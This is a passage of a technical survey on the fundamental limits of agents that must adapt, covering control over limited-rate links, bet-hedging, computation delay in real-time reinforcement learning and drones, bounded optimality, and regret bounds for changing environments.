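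The required rate is often small. Controlling a tilt that grows by 10% a step requires at least 0.14 bits a step, or about 7 bits a second at 50 steps a second. If a shift in the cargo raises the growth to 30%, the minimum rises to 19 bits a second. A link that carries 10 useful bits a second would then no longer be enough, however well the agent adapted. The tilt also keeps growing while the agent computes a response, which makes it harder to control.

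Stabilisation depends on how much a sensor reveals about the unstable part of the state, not on how much data it sends. In fog, a camera may send millions of bits a second and reveal nothing about the tilt. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) extends the idea from links to sensors, and proves that stabilisation is impossible unless information flows from the unstable part of the state to the observations at a minimum rate. A designer can therefore rule out a sensor by showing that its information flow is below this rate.

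An agent that doesn't know the dynamics needs still more information. Even if it measures the tilt perfectly at 10 degrees, a growth factor anywhere from 1.05 to 1.15 means the next tilt could be anywhere from 10.5 to 11.5 degrees. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) derives limits that depend on this uncertainty as well as on the instability. An agent therefore needs more information just after the dynamics change than it will once it has learned the new growth factor. Control can still be possible when the growth factor varies at random with no upper limit. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) studies the control of such a system with a finite number of bits.

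Noise in the link causes a different problem, because a run of lost messages can let the error grow very large. If one message in ten is lost and the tilt doubles with each loss, three losses in a row multiply the tilt by eight. Any given three messages are all lost with probability 1 in 1,000, and each further doubling is only ten times less likely. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, prove that over a broad class of noisy links, the probability of a large deviation can fall no faster than a power of its size. Very large deviations are then much more common than under a normal distribution, which matters if one of them would be a disaster. They also show that the usual measure of a link's capacity does not determine whether control is possible, because it does not account for how quickly errors in older messages are corrected. In a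 system with several unstable directions, they find that the link must meet a separate requirement for each one.

Older limits in control engineering, such as Bode's from 1945, applied mainly to linear controllers. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) points out that limits derived from information theory hold for any stabilising controller that acts only on what it has observed so far, including one trained by reinforcement learning.

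### Cues, and hedging without them

The limits so far concern a single agent. When gains multiply each period, as for a growing population or a gambler who reinvests all winnings, the value of information takes an especially simple form. *The Physics of Life* (2025) credits the mathematics to Kelly, who studied gambling. Bergstrom and Lachmann apply it to organisms in *The fitness value of information*.

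Take a plant that lives for one year. Three years in four are wet and the rest are dry, at random. Each seed grows into either a wet-weather or a dry-weather plant, which leaves four seeds if it matches the year and none if it doesn't. All the plants experience the same weather. The long-run growth of the population depends on how it divides its seeds between the two types:

| Strategy | Growth in a wet year | Growth in a dry year | Average of yearly growth | Long-run growth per year |
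|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wet-weather plants | ×4 | ×0 | 3 | Extinction |
| Half of each | ×2 | ×2 | 2 | ×2 |
| 75% wet, 25% dry | ×3 | ×1 | 2.5 | ×2.28 |
| Matching a perfect forecast | ×4 | ×4 | 4 | ×4 |

Producing only wet-weather plants gives the highest average yearly growth of any strategy without a forecast, but the first dry year kills the whole population. Growth factors multiply over the years, so the population does best in the long run by maximising the average logarithm of growth. In this model, that means matching the share of seeds that become wet-weather plants to the share of years that are wet, a strategy biologists call *bet-hedging*.

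A perfect forecast raises long-run growth from 2.28 to 4. On a logarithmic scale, this gain is 0.81 bits, which equals the mutual information between the forecast and the weather. The gain also equals the mutual information when the forecast is imperfect. For example, a forecast that is right 90% of the time in each kind of weather carries 0.41 bits and raises the best long-run growth to 3.03. The number of seeds per plant does not affect the gain in bits.

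The growth gained from information can determine whether a population survives. *Cooperation and antagonism in information exchange in a growth scenario* (2015) describes a population that halves at every step without information about its environment and doubles with a perfect cue. It also notes that mutual information is only an upper limit on a cue's value when one type of organism can cope with several environments. If a mismatched plant left two seeds instead of none, the best strategy without a forecast would be to produce only wet-weather plants. A perfect forecast would still carry 0.81 bits but would add only 0.25 bits of growth. Versatility therefore makes both hedging and sensing less valuable.

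The benefit of hedging also depends on the plants sharing the same weather. If each plant's year were wet or dry independently of the others, a large population of wet-weather plants would triple every year, and hedging would only slow its growth. Similarly, if an agent's rewards add up instead of multiplying, a bad year loses it only that year's reward, so it should choose the action with the highest average reward.

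The theory applies to an environment that keeps switching between known conditions with known frequencies. It does not cover changes in the frequencies themselves. If dry years become three times as common as wet ones and the plants keep producing 75% wet-weather seeds, which was the best proportion for the old climate, their long-run growth falls to 1.32, while a population with the right proportions would still achieve 2.28. The loss is 0.79 bits a year, which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new frequencies and the old ones, and it continues until the population's proportions change.

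Bacteria hedge against antibiotics, but *Information theory and adaptation* (2010) noted that no experiment had yet shown whether they could achieve the full gain in growth that the theory allows.

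## Limits set by computing time and memory

The limits on sensing and action would apply even to an agent with instant computation and unlimited memory. Real agents take time to choose an action, and the world keeps changing while they do. Simulators usually wait for the agent's action before moving to the next step. Moving an agent from such a simulator to a world that runs in real time therefore changes its environment, even if every physical law stays the same.

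### Losses from learning, inaction and delay

Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, divide an agent's regret in a world that never pauses into three parts:

total regret = learning regret + inaction regret + delay regret

Learning regret is the reward the agent loses while it finds out which actions work. Inaction regret comes from steps on which the agent has no decision ready and a default behaviour, such as doing nothing, takes over. Delay regret comes from acting on an out-of-date observation.

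Let m be the length of one step of the environment, d the time the agent needs to compute a decision, and i the time between its actions. Over a period T, the three parts grow in the worst case at least in proportion to

learning: √(T/i)

inaction: (T/i) × (i − m)/m

delay: (T/i) × (1 − p^(d/m)), with d/m rounded up

Here p measures how predictable the environment is. It is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation, so p = 1 means that nothing happens by chance.

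Suppose a step lasts 20 milliseconds and a decision takes 200. An agent that finishes each decision before starting the next acts on one step in ten and takes a default action on the rest. If the right action earns 1 point and the default earns nothing, the agent loses 45 of the 50 points available each second through inaction alone. Regret from learning grows only with the square root of time, so its average per second shrinks towards zero, but regret from inaction stays at 45 points a second however much experience the agent gathers.

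More hardware can remove this loss. Riemer and colleagues run several copies of the policy at once and stagger their starting times. With ten copies that start 20 milliseconds apart, one finishes at every step. If all ten started together, they would also finish together, and nine of their answers would be wasted.

The delay remains, since each action still depends on an observation ten steps old. Suppose the state stays the same with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise jumps to one of very many others, each needing a different action. The probability that the state is still the same after ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the delay term is about 0.65. The agent with one copy earns about 1.7 out of 50 points a second, and the agent with ten copies earns about 17.

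The proof by Riemer and colleagues uses a slightly different example, where the state moves one place at a time round a cycle. With these numbers, the loss in that example is smaller than their formula gives. After ten steps the state is more likely to have moved one place (39%) than none (35%), so an agent that assumes one move loses 0.61 per action instead of 0.65. The version with random jumps avoids this problem.

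Both versions describe worst cases. Riemer and colleagues also give a tighter bound, which counts only changes that alter the best action. For example, a lander's height changes at every step, but firing the main engine may remain the best action for the next twenty steps.

Because of the delay term, a slower network can perform worse even if it chooses more accurately. For example, a small network might take 40 milliseconds and choose correctly 80% of the time when its observation is current, while a large one takes 200 milliseconds and chooses correctly 95% of the time. If both run in staggered copies in the environment with random jumps and p = 0.9, the small network acts correctly on about 65% of steps and the large one on 33%. With p = 0.99, the figures are 78% and 86%. The two perform equally well when p is about 0.98. A shift that only makes the environment less predictable can therefore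 change which network performs better.

Robots often avoid standing idle by planning a *chunk* of several actions at once and computing the next chunk while they carry out the current one. According to *SmoothRL* (2026), this overlap between computing and acting has become standard for large general-purpose robot policies. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes three problems with it: the new chunk may not fit the movement the robot has just made, it depends on an old observation, and the robot cannot react to surprises until the chunk ends. One remedy, VLASH, uses the actions already under way to predict where the robot's body will be when the new chunk starts, but it does not predict where a person who walks into the robot's path will be.

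Delay also interferes with learning. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) found that one reinforcement learning method for improving robot policies was ineffective when applied unchanged to delayed actions. The agent needs information about which actions are still waiting to run, because they largely determine where it will be when its new action takes effect.

### Large networks in games that do not pause

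Riemer and colleagues tested staggering on a simulated Game Boy running at its normal speed of about 60 frames a second. The simulator pressed no button when the agent had no decision ready. On their processors, an agent with a single copy of the policy acted every 5 frames if its network had 1 million parameters, every 8 frames with 10 million and every 70 frames with 100 million. A network with a billion parameters had a delay of almost 600 frames, or about ten seconds.

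In *Pokémon Blue*, the game waits for the player, so a slow agent takes longer but does not lose battles as a result. Agents that ran staggered copies of a 100-million-parameter network won battles and caught wild Pokémon faster than agents that ran a single copy. Progress per button press did not differ significantly, so the gain came from pressing buttons more often. Smaller networks gained less, partly because the game can take up to 17 frames to respond.

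Slow decisions do more harm in Tetris because the pieces keep falling. Agents with a single copy scored no better than random play at 1 million parameters and above, while staggered agents scored much higher at large sizes. The effect of delay varied across three Atari games in the way the delay term predicts. Staggered agents beat the human score at *Krull*, which is fairly predictable, despite long delays. They struggled to reach human level at *Boxing*, where the opponent moves erratically, even with a delay of three frames.

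For Tetris and Atari, Riemer and colleagues gave a small network the delays they had measured for larger ones. The results therefore show how much delay an agent can tolerate in each game, but not whether a larger network would play better. Play in *Pokémon* and Tetris was also far below human level, and they suspect that more intricate play would suffer more from delay. Staggering requires many processor cores, because each copy had its own and the number of copies grew in proportion to the time per decision. A battery-powered robot may be unable to run that many.

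In *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the delay between observation and action. A network computes its answer layer by layer, so if each layer takes δ steps, a network with N layers acts on an observation that is Nδ steps old. The layers can work in parallel, with the first starting on a new observation while the second handles the previous one. The network then makes decisions more often, but each decision is still based on an observation that is Nδ steps old.

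The researchers therefore added *temporal skip connections*, which carry new information past some of the layers. The network processes the latest observation quickly but roughly, and older ones through its full depth. For N layers that take δ steps each, this reduces the delay in the worst-case bound from Nδ steps to δ. With three layers, four steps per layer and p = 0.9, the delay term falls from 0.72 to 0.34. The agent also receives its own recent actions. Without them, even a perfectly predictable environment would seem random to it, because the result of each new action depends on earlier actions that are still taking effect.

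In tests on simulated robots, the Hopper lost no performance relative to an agent without delay, even when each layer took four steps. The Walker and the Ant lost none with one or two steps per layer, though the Ant seems to have also benefited from skip connections for other reasons. HalfCheetah, the running robot, scored about 7,900 with one step per layer, compared with 11,700 for an agent without delay. Training the network to imitate a policy that scored 11,000 gave only 7,590, which suggests that the short path through the network was too simple for the task. On MinAtar, a set of small arcade games, the best design reached only about half the score of an agent without delay.

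### Language models against the clock

Language models that reason at length before they act face the same problem on a larger scale. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to play *Frogger* and *Snake*. Depending on the speed setting, the game advanced after every 400, 200, 100 or 50 tokens, whether or not the model had chosen an action. A model trained on paused versions of the games lost at least 97% of its reward at the highest speed.

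The researchers then made three changes, one after another. They trained the model on games that did not pause. They inserted each new game state into the model's reasoning as it arrived, so the model could change course partway through. Finally, they started training at a slow 1,600 tokens per step and gradually raised the speed. The table shows the reward in *Snake*, on new layouts of the training tasks and on a task the model had not been trained on.

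| Training | Training tasks, 200 tokens per step | 100 | 50 | New task, 200 tokens per step | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused games | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Games that do not pause | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| With new states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| With gradually rising speed | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

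Most of the original failure was therefore due to training rather than the model's speed, since the model and token limits were the same in every row. But reward still fell as time ran short, especially on the new task. Each training run ended at the speed used in the test, so the results do not show how an agent would cope if the game suddenly sped up.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) took a different approach, AgileThinker, which runs a slow planner and a fast decision-maker side by side. In the paper's tests, it did better than either alone as the games became harder and faster. In tests by Schneider and colleagues, AgileThinker earned an average of only 18% of the reward on new tasks. However, Schneider's team had built it on a model trained in paused games, so this comparison mainly shows the value of training under time pressure.

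### How fast a drone can fly

The trade-off between sensing, computing and acting is easiest to see in a drone that must stop before it hits an obstacle. The drone detects obstacles at a range R, takes a time τ to react, and then brakes with deceleration a. At speed v, it covers vτ before it starts to brake and v²/(2a) while braking, so it can stop in time only if

vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ R

| Range | Reaction time | Braking | Top speed |
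|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.5 s | 10 m/s² | 10.0 m/s |
| 10 m | 0.1 s | 10 m/s² | 13.2 m/s |
| 10 m | 0.5 s | 20 m/s² | 12.4 m/s |
| 20 m | 0.5 s | 10 m/s² | 15.6 m/s |

Faster computing has a limited effect here. Even with instant reactions, the drone in the first row could fly at only 14.1 m/s, which is slower than it could fly with twice the range. Reaction time matters more when the range is short. If fog cuts the range to 1 metre, the top speed falls to 1.7 m/s. Doubling the braking then raises it only to 1.8 m/s, while cutting the reaction time to 0.1 seconds raises it to 3.6 m/s.

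A drone in a hurry would swerve instead of stopping. *How Fast Is Too Fast?* (2019) analyses this case for a drone that keeps its forward speed and moves sideways by a distance w, speeding up and then slowing to a halt:

v ≤ R / ( τ + 2√(w/a) )

Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, apply this formula to the sensor delays reported in the earlier work. For a range of 2 metres, a sideways move of 0.8 metres and an acceleration of 10 m/s², the top speed is 3.38 m/s with a single camera (a delay of 26 milliseconds), 3.43 m/s with a stereo pair (17 milliseconds) and 3.49 m/s with an event camera (7 milliseconds), which records changes in brightness at each pixel as they happen. The event camera's delay is nearly three quarters shorter than the single camera's, but the top speed is only 3% higher because the swerve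 itself takes 0.57 seconds.

The faster sensor raises top speed more on a more agile drone. At an acceleration of 200 m/s², the same reduction in delay would raise it from 13.1 to 15.0 m/s, or 14%. Falanga, Kleber and Scaramuzza (2020), in *Dynamic obstacle avoidance for quadrotors with event cameras*, used an event camera because typical reaction times of tens of milliseconds were too long for fast-moving obstacles. However, *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) also counts the time a drone needs to rotate before it can accelerate sideways, which a faster sensor does not reduce.

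Mandaokar and Rinner also measured these delays on a drone that dodged thrown balls using radar. Processing each radar frame took about 14 milliseconds. The system then typically needed another 61 milliseconds to track the ball and decide to move, and the swerve took about 330 milliseconds. The drone avoided the ball in all 20 indoor flights and all 39 outdoor manoeuvres.

When the obstacle also moves, the limit applies to the closing speed, which is how fast the two approach each other. With these delays, each extra metre of detection range allows about 2.5 m/s more closing speed. If the drone can handle a closing speed of 12 m/s and a ball comes straight at it at 8 m/s, the drone should fly no faster than 4 m/s. This limit is an example of the maximum rate of change that Glukhov expected every agent to have, and it depends on sensing, computing and action together.

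### The best program for the hardware

If every decision takes time, it is unfair to judge an agent against the policy that would earn the most reward with instant computing. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian propose bounded optimality as the standard instead, and distinguish it from two others. A *perfectly rational* agent would take the best action at every moment given what it knows, which is impossible in any non-trivial environment because choosing takes time. A *calculatively rational* agent eventually finds the action that was best when it began to think. Their example is a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

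An agent could instead work out how much thinking each decision deserves. But that calculation takes time as well, and it is often harder than the original decision. Russell and Subramanian avoid the problem by comparing whole programs instead of single actions or calculations. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if it runs the program

l* = the program l, among all those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

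where V is how well the agent performs in environment E when M runs l. The chosen program may make poor decisions in some situations, as long as no other program for the same machine does better overall.

Which of the two networks from the earlier example is better depends on the hardware. In the environment where p = 0.9, the small network was better, acting correctly on 65% of steps compared with 33% for the large one. On a machine five times as fast, the small network's delay falls to one step and the large one's to two. The large network is then better, acting correctly on 77% of steps compared with 72% for the small one.

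Limits on memory can also change which behaviour is best. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's result on the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to defect. If players with unlimited memory know the number of rounds, their only stable strategy is to defect throughout. If their memory is small enough compared with the number of rounds, there is a stable outcome in which they cooperate almost fully.

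Bounded optimality gives designers an achievable target, but not a method for finding a program that meets it. Russell and Subramanian construct such programs for a simple class of machines, using a model of an automated mail-sorting facility as an example. They also define a looser standard, under which a program only has to match the best one when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor. Both standards are defined relative to a particular environment, so a program that was bounded-optimal before a shift may not be afterwards, even on the same hardware.

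### When information has a price

Another approach leaves the details of the machine aside and charges the agent for the information it uses. Baryshnikov and Onaran (2026), in *Efficiency-Complexity Tradeoff and Constrained Percolation*, trace this idea back to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that limits on memory, computation and information shape real decisions. For a single decision, the usual form of the objective is

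J(π) = E[R] − λ × I(S; A)

I(S; A) is the mutual information between the situation S and the agent's action A, or how closely the agent fits its actions to its circumstances. The price λ is in points per nat. If λ is zero, this is the ordinary expected reward. Otherwise the best policy has the form

π(a | s) ∝ π̄(a) × exp( R(s, a) / λ )

where π̄(a) is how often the agent takes action a across all situations. When information is cheap, the reward term dominates and the agent picks the best action for each situation. When it is expensive, the agent relies on the actions it takes most often anyway.

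Suppose the lander whose wires may be crossed earns 1 point for firing the correct engine and loses 0.5 points for each nat of information it gathers about the wiring. If the wires are crossed half the time, the best policy gathers about 0.33 nats and chooses correctly 88% of the time. If they are crossed only 10% of the time, the best policy gathers no information, always assumes normal wiring and is right 90% of the time. In that second case, gathering information would raise the agent's net score only if the deduction were less than about 0.46 points per nat.

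An agent with scarce capacity should therefore ignore rare conditions completely rather than just attend to them less. This is sensible while they stay rare, but if crossed wires later become as common as normal ones, the agent will be right only half the time and will not be using the evidence that could reveal the change. Higher stakes make that evidence worth using again. If the right choice earned 10 points instead of 1, the agent would use it even with a penalty for processing information of up to about 4.6 points per nat.

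Mutual information is only a rough measure of mental effort. A chess player with 35 legal moves needs at most about 5 bits to specify one of them, but finding the best one can take an enormous amount of computing. Mutual information suits agents limited mainly by how much information they can take in or store, but it can greatly underestimate how much computing a hard calculation needs.

Baryshnikov and Onaran measure complexity by the number of routes an agent can consider. In their simplest model, the agent crosses a series of layers with b options at each step, and each option takes a random time that averages 1 unit. The quickest route through many layers takes an average of μ units per layer, where

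μ − 1 − ln μ = ln b

μ is 1 with one option and falls to about 0.23, 0.10 and 0.05 with two, four and eight options. Each doubling adds one bit to the description of every step, so the first bit lowers μ by 0.77 units per layer, the second by 0.13 and the third by 0.05. If handling each bit took 0.1 units per layer, the agent should consider four options but not eight. Baryshnikov and Onaran prove a similar pattern of diminishing returns for routes on a grid with a limited number of turns.

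### A world bigger than the agent

Limited memory may also prevent an agent from ever finishing learning. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) credit Javed and Sutton with the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is much larger than any agent in it. If so, an agent may be unable to store a policy that works everywhere, and it should keep revising an approximate one to suit its present surroundings.

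Suppose a lander's wires switch between normal and crossed every 1,000 steps, and the agent can remember only one wiring and can't count the steps. If it settles on one wiring, it is right half the time. If it relearns the wiring within 20 steps of each switch, it is right at least 98% of the time. The switches follow a fixed rule, so by the strict definition the environment never shifts, but the agent still has to keep learning because the rule doesn't fit in its memory.

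Earlier formal versions of the argument set an explicit limit on the agent's memory or computation. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such limits can be arbitrary and hard to implement, and may reduce the benefit of making an agent larger. They instead treat the agent as part of the environment. Their example is Conway's *Game of Life*, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. This rule is enough to run any computer program, so a pattern of cells could in principle be an agent, with some cells as its memory and others as its inputs and outputs. The agent occupies a finite part of the grid, so it remains smaller than its world however large it grows.

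The researchers prove that such an agent is equivalent to an ordinary agent that sees only part of an environment with infinitely many states. They define a goal called *interactivity*, on which an agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. The agent's capacity limits its score, because it needs capacity both to behave in complex ways and to predict that behaviour. An agent that stops learning falls short of the best possible score.

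This conclusion depends heavily on the goal. Interactivity rewards an agent for continually learning to predict new behaviour, so agents that stop learning score badly. With an ordinary reward, a very small agent can sometimes stop learning without earning less reward. For example, a thermostat is far simpler than the weather but can keep a room warm with one fixed rule. The big world argument applies when the best action depends on more of the world than the agent can store and the agent's present surroundings last long enough to be worth learning.

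The experiments tested whether neural networks can keep learning in this way. Lewandowski and colleagues approximated an agent's interactivity by measuring how much lower its prediction errors were than those of a copy that stopped learning. The agents chose their own behaviour, so they created the changes they had to learn. Standard deep networks had difficulty sustaining their interactivity. Deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps that let standard networks represent complicated functions, sustained more interactivity as their size increased. The ability to represent complicated functions was evidently not enough to keep a network learning. This evidence comes from one artificial task, so it does not show how much continual learning would help a deployed agent.

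## Limits on learning when the environment keeps changing

Even with unlimited memory and instant computation, an agent would lose reward in a changing environment, because it learns from data that goes out of date. Glukhov's third question was whether there are fundamental limits on how close to optimal such an agent can come. Researchers have proved that these limits exist, at least in the worst case, and have found algorithms that come close to them. The main limit depends on how long the agent runs and on the variation budget B, the total amount by which the environment changes.

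### The cost of relearning

The simplest setting is the *bandit problem*, named after slot machines. At every step the agent picks one of several actions and sees a noisy reward for that action only. There are no states, so one choice doesn't affect the next. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an average loss of 0.01 per step is 1% of the most an agent could earn.

Suppose first that nothing changes for a block of H steps, and that one of two actions has a slightly higher average reward. Because rewards are noisy, an agent needs about 1/gap² tries to tell which action is better, where the gap is the difference between their averages. If the gap is 1/√H, that takes about H tries, or the whole block. The agent therefore chooses the worse action for a large part of the block and loses about H × 1/√H = √H in total reward. A larger gap would be easier to detect, and a smaller one would reduce the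 loss from each mistake, so this gap is about the worst possible.

Now let the best action change unpredictably from block to block, so that nothing learned in one block helps in the next. Over T steps there are T/H blocks, and

total loss ≈ (T/H) × √H = T/√H

Shorter blocks cause a larger loss, but they also use up more of the variation budget. Each change alters the rewards by about 1/√H, so the changes add up to

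B ≈ (T/H) × (1/√H), which gives H ≈ (T/B)^(2/3)

Putting this H into the first formula gives the limit:

dynamic regret ≥ about B^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) introduced this way of budgeting change in bandit problems, with a lower bound on regret and an algorithm that achieves it. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) gives the version for K actions, in which KB takes the place of B, so having eight times as many actions doubles the loss. For a run of a million steps, ignoring constants and the number of actions, the hardest environments look like this:

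| Variation budget B | Steps per block | Number of blocks | Gap between actions | Loss per block | Average loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 10% |

The average loss per step is about (B/T)^(1/3), so in the long run it depends on the average change per step, B/T. If the environment eventually stops changing, B stops growing and the average loss falls towards zero. The loss also falls towards zero, though slowly, if B grows more slowly than T. For example, if B grows as √T, the loss is about 10% after a million steps and 1% after a trillion. But if the environment keeps changing by 0.001 per step on average, the worst-case loss stays at about 10% for as long as the agent runs. *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same conclusion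 for a class of reinforcement learning problems, showing that no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss will vanish when total change grows in proportion to time.

In this bound, the loss rises smoothly with the rate of change, with no sharp cut-off like the maximum rate that Glukhov expected. The maximum therefore depends on how much loss the designer will accept. Keeping the worst-case loss to 5% requires an average change of at most 0.05³, or 0.000125, per step. Because this limit is the cube of the acceptable loss, halving the acceptable loss cuts the limit to an eighth.

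### Environments with states

Most agents face more than a bandit problem, since their actions affect what happens later. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, prove a corresponding bound for tasks divided into episodes of h steps. With S states and A actions, every algorithm meets some environment in which

dynamic regret ≥ about (S × A × B)^(1/3) × h^(2/3) × T^(2/3)

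The proof again divides the run into segments. The rewards stay the same throughout, but the dynamics change in each new segment so that the agent's earlier experience is useless there.

The number of states now affects how much reward an agent loses. In a long enough run, an agent can lose ten times as much on a task with 1,000 times as many states, for the same amount of change. It can avoid some of this loss if the environment has a simple structure. Zhou and colleagues study environments whose rewards and dynamics depend linearly on d known features, such as height or speed. Their lower bound depends on d instead of the number of states, so it can be modest even with infinitely many states. The powers of B and T are the same as before.

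### Restarts, windows and tests

The hard cases also suggest discarding data older than about one block. The simplest way to do this is to restart on a schedule. Mao and colleagues' algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, erases everything it has learned at fixed intervals. Between restarts, it picks the action with the highest plausible value, which is its current estimate plus a bonus for actions it has tried less often and another to allow for changes since the last restart.

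RestartQ-UCB's guaranteed regret exceeds the lower bound by a factor of h^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, where h is the number of steps in an episode. That is a factor of ten for episodes of 1,000 steps. Mao and colleagues suspect that the lower bound can be tightened. They also tested the algorithm on a simulated combination lock that was hard to explore and changed abruptly. RestartQ-UCB earned 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts, and 2.52 times as much as a method that restarted but explored only by occasionally taking random actions. This suggests that restarting helps little unless the agent also explores well afterwards.

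A sliding window discards old data gradually. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, analyse an agent that learns only from its last w steps. In the simplest case its regret is at most about

w × B + T/√w

The first term is the loss from outdated data, and the second is the loss from having too little data to average out the noise. For a million steps and B = 1, a window of 10,000 steps limits the average loss to about 2%. If B is 1,000, the same window gives no useful bound, because the first term exceeds the maximum possible reward. Shortening the window to 100 steps would then limit the loss to about 20%, but if B were 1, the shorter window would allow a loss of 10% instead of about 2%.

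The third approach is to restart only when a statistical test suggests that the environment has changed. The agent can then keep its data while the environment is stable, but it detects changes with a delay and sometimes restarts when nothing has changed.

### Not knowing how much will change

The right window or restart schedule depends on B, which an agent rarely knows in advance. Cheung and colleagues therefore treat the choice of window as a separate bandit problem. The agent divides its run into blocks, tries a window length in each, and gradually favours the lengths that earn more reward. The upper bound on regret then grows as B^(1/4) × T^(3/4). For a million steps, not knowing B raises the bound on average loss from 1% to about 3% when B is 1, and from 10% to about 18% when B is 1,000. Mao and colleagues use a similar method to choose how often to restart, which adds a term to the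 bound that also grows as T^(3/4). These are upper bounds, so the agents may do better in practice.

In *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (October 2026), Zhang examines how much of the loss is unavoidable by removing the noise, so that trying an action once shows its exact current reward. The agent still has to check the actions it isn't using, because one of them may have improved. If the agent knows B and B is at least 1, the lowest regret it can guarantee over T steps is about √(BT), ignoring the number of actions. Over a million steps, that is 0.1% per step when B is 1 and about 3% when B is 1,000, compared with 1% and 10% with noise.

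The rest of the loss arises because the agent sees only the reward of the action it chose. An agent that saw the exact reward of every action could choose whichever action was best on the previous step, and would lose at most about 2B in total, or 0.2% per step when B is 1,000.

To find the cost of not knowing B, Zhang uses a very simple family of environments. With two actions, the first might always pay 0.5 and the second 0.25, except that the second may jump to 0.75 at some unknown step and stay there. The agent knows all this, but not whether or when the jump will come. Suppose it checks the second action at random times during a run of a million steps:

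| Chance of checking at each step | Expected loss from checking if nothing changes | Further expected loss if the second action improves near the start |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 250,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 | 250 |

Zhang proves that no policy can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. An agent that knows the environment won't change can skip checking and lose nothing, and one that knows a change is possible can check about 1,000 times. An agent without this information must lose more in one case or the other.

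From this Zhang derives a general result for noise-free bandits. Any agent that doesn't know B will, in some environment, have a regret at least (T/K)^(1/4)/128 times the rate an agent could guarantee if it knew B. Because of the 128, this factor exceeds 1 only when there are more than about 270 million steps for each action. The table shows a large effect after far fewer steps, so the constant is probably far from the best possible.

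Not knowing B adds proportionally less to an agent's loss when rewards are noisy. With noisy rewards, an agent can lose about √T, or 1,000 points in this example, even if nothing changes, so losing 250 points to checking for change hardly affects the total. This makes it possible for an algorithm to match the best rate for noisy rewards without knowing B, and Wei and Luo found one in 2021, called MASTER. It runs many copies of an ordinary learning algorithm over different lengths of time and uses their results to test for change.

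MASTER takes a very long time to become useful. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) found that its change test is ineffective unless a run lasts at least 1.24 billion steps. In shorter runs, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random times. Its performance guarantee is of no use unless a run lasts at least 400 trillion steps. An agent that makes 50 decisions a second would need more than nine months to reach the first figure and about 250,000 years to reach the second. In the paper's experiments, methods with dedicated change detectors, built on the theory behind CUSUM, found the changes and earned more reward. They lack MASTER's proof of an optimal rate, so no known method combines that proof with good performance in runs of realistic length.

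### The computing cost of a small change

Regret bounds measure lost reward, not computing time. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) examine how much computation an agent needs to adapt to a change when it knows exactly what has changed. The agent has already solved a task with S states, A actions and h steps. Then, for one action in one state, some probability moves from one possible next state to another. The agent must update its estimate of the best total reward it can expect from the start of the task.

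In the worst case, the time per update, averaged over a long series of such changes, is nearly proportional to S × A × h. With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, updating after a change to two numbers takes on the order of a billion operations. The same limit applies even to a rough estimate, where the agent only has to distinguish a best total of at least h/4 from one of at most h/100.

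The proof links the updates to the problem of deciding, given two collections of n sets each, whether any set in the first contains a set in the second. Papadimitriou and Peng build the first collection into the environment, then add the second collection's sets one by one, making a short series of small changes for each. After each addition, the best total reward is high only if a set in the first collection contains the added set. An agent that could update quickly would therefore solve the set problem much faster than by comparing all n² pairs.

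The set problem has been shown to be that hard only if the *strong exponential time hypothesis* is true. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm for finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions can be much faster in general than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and both remain unproved, though Papadimitriou and Peng describe the hypothesis as widely accepted.

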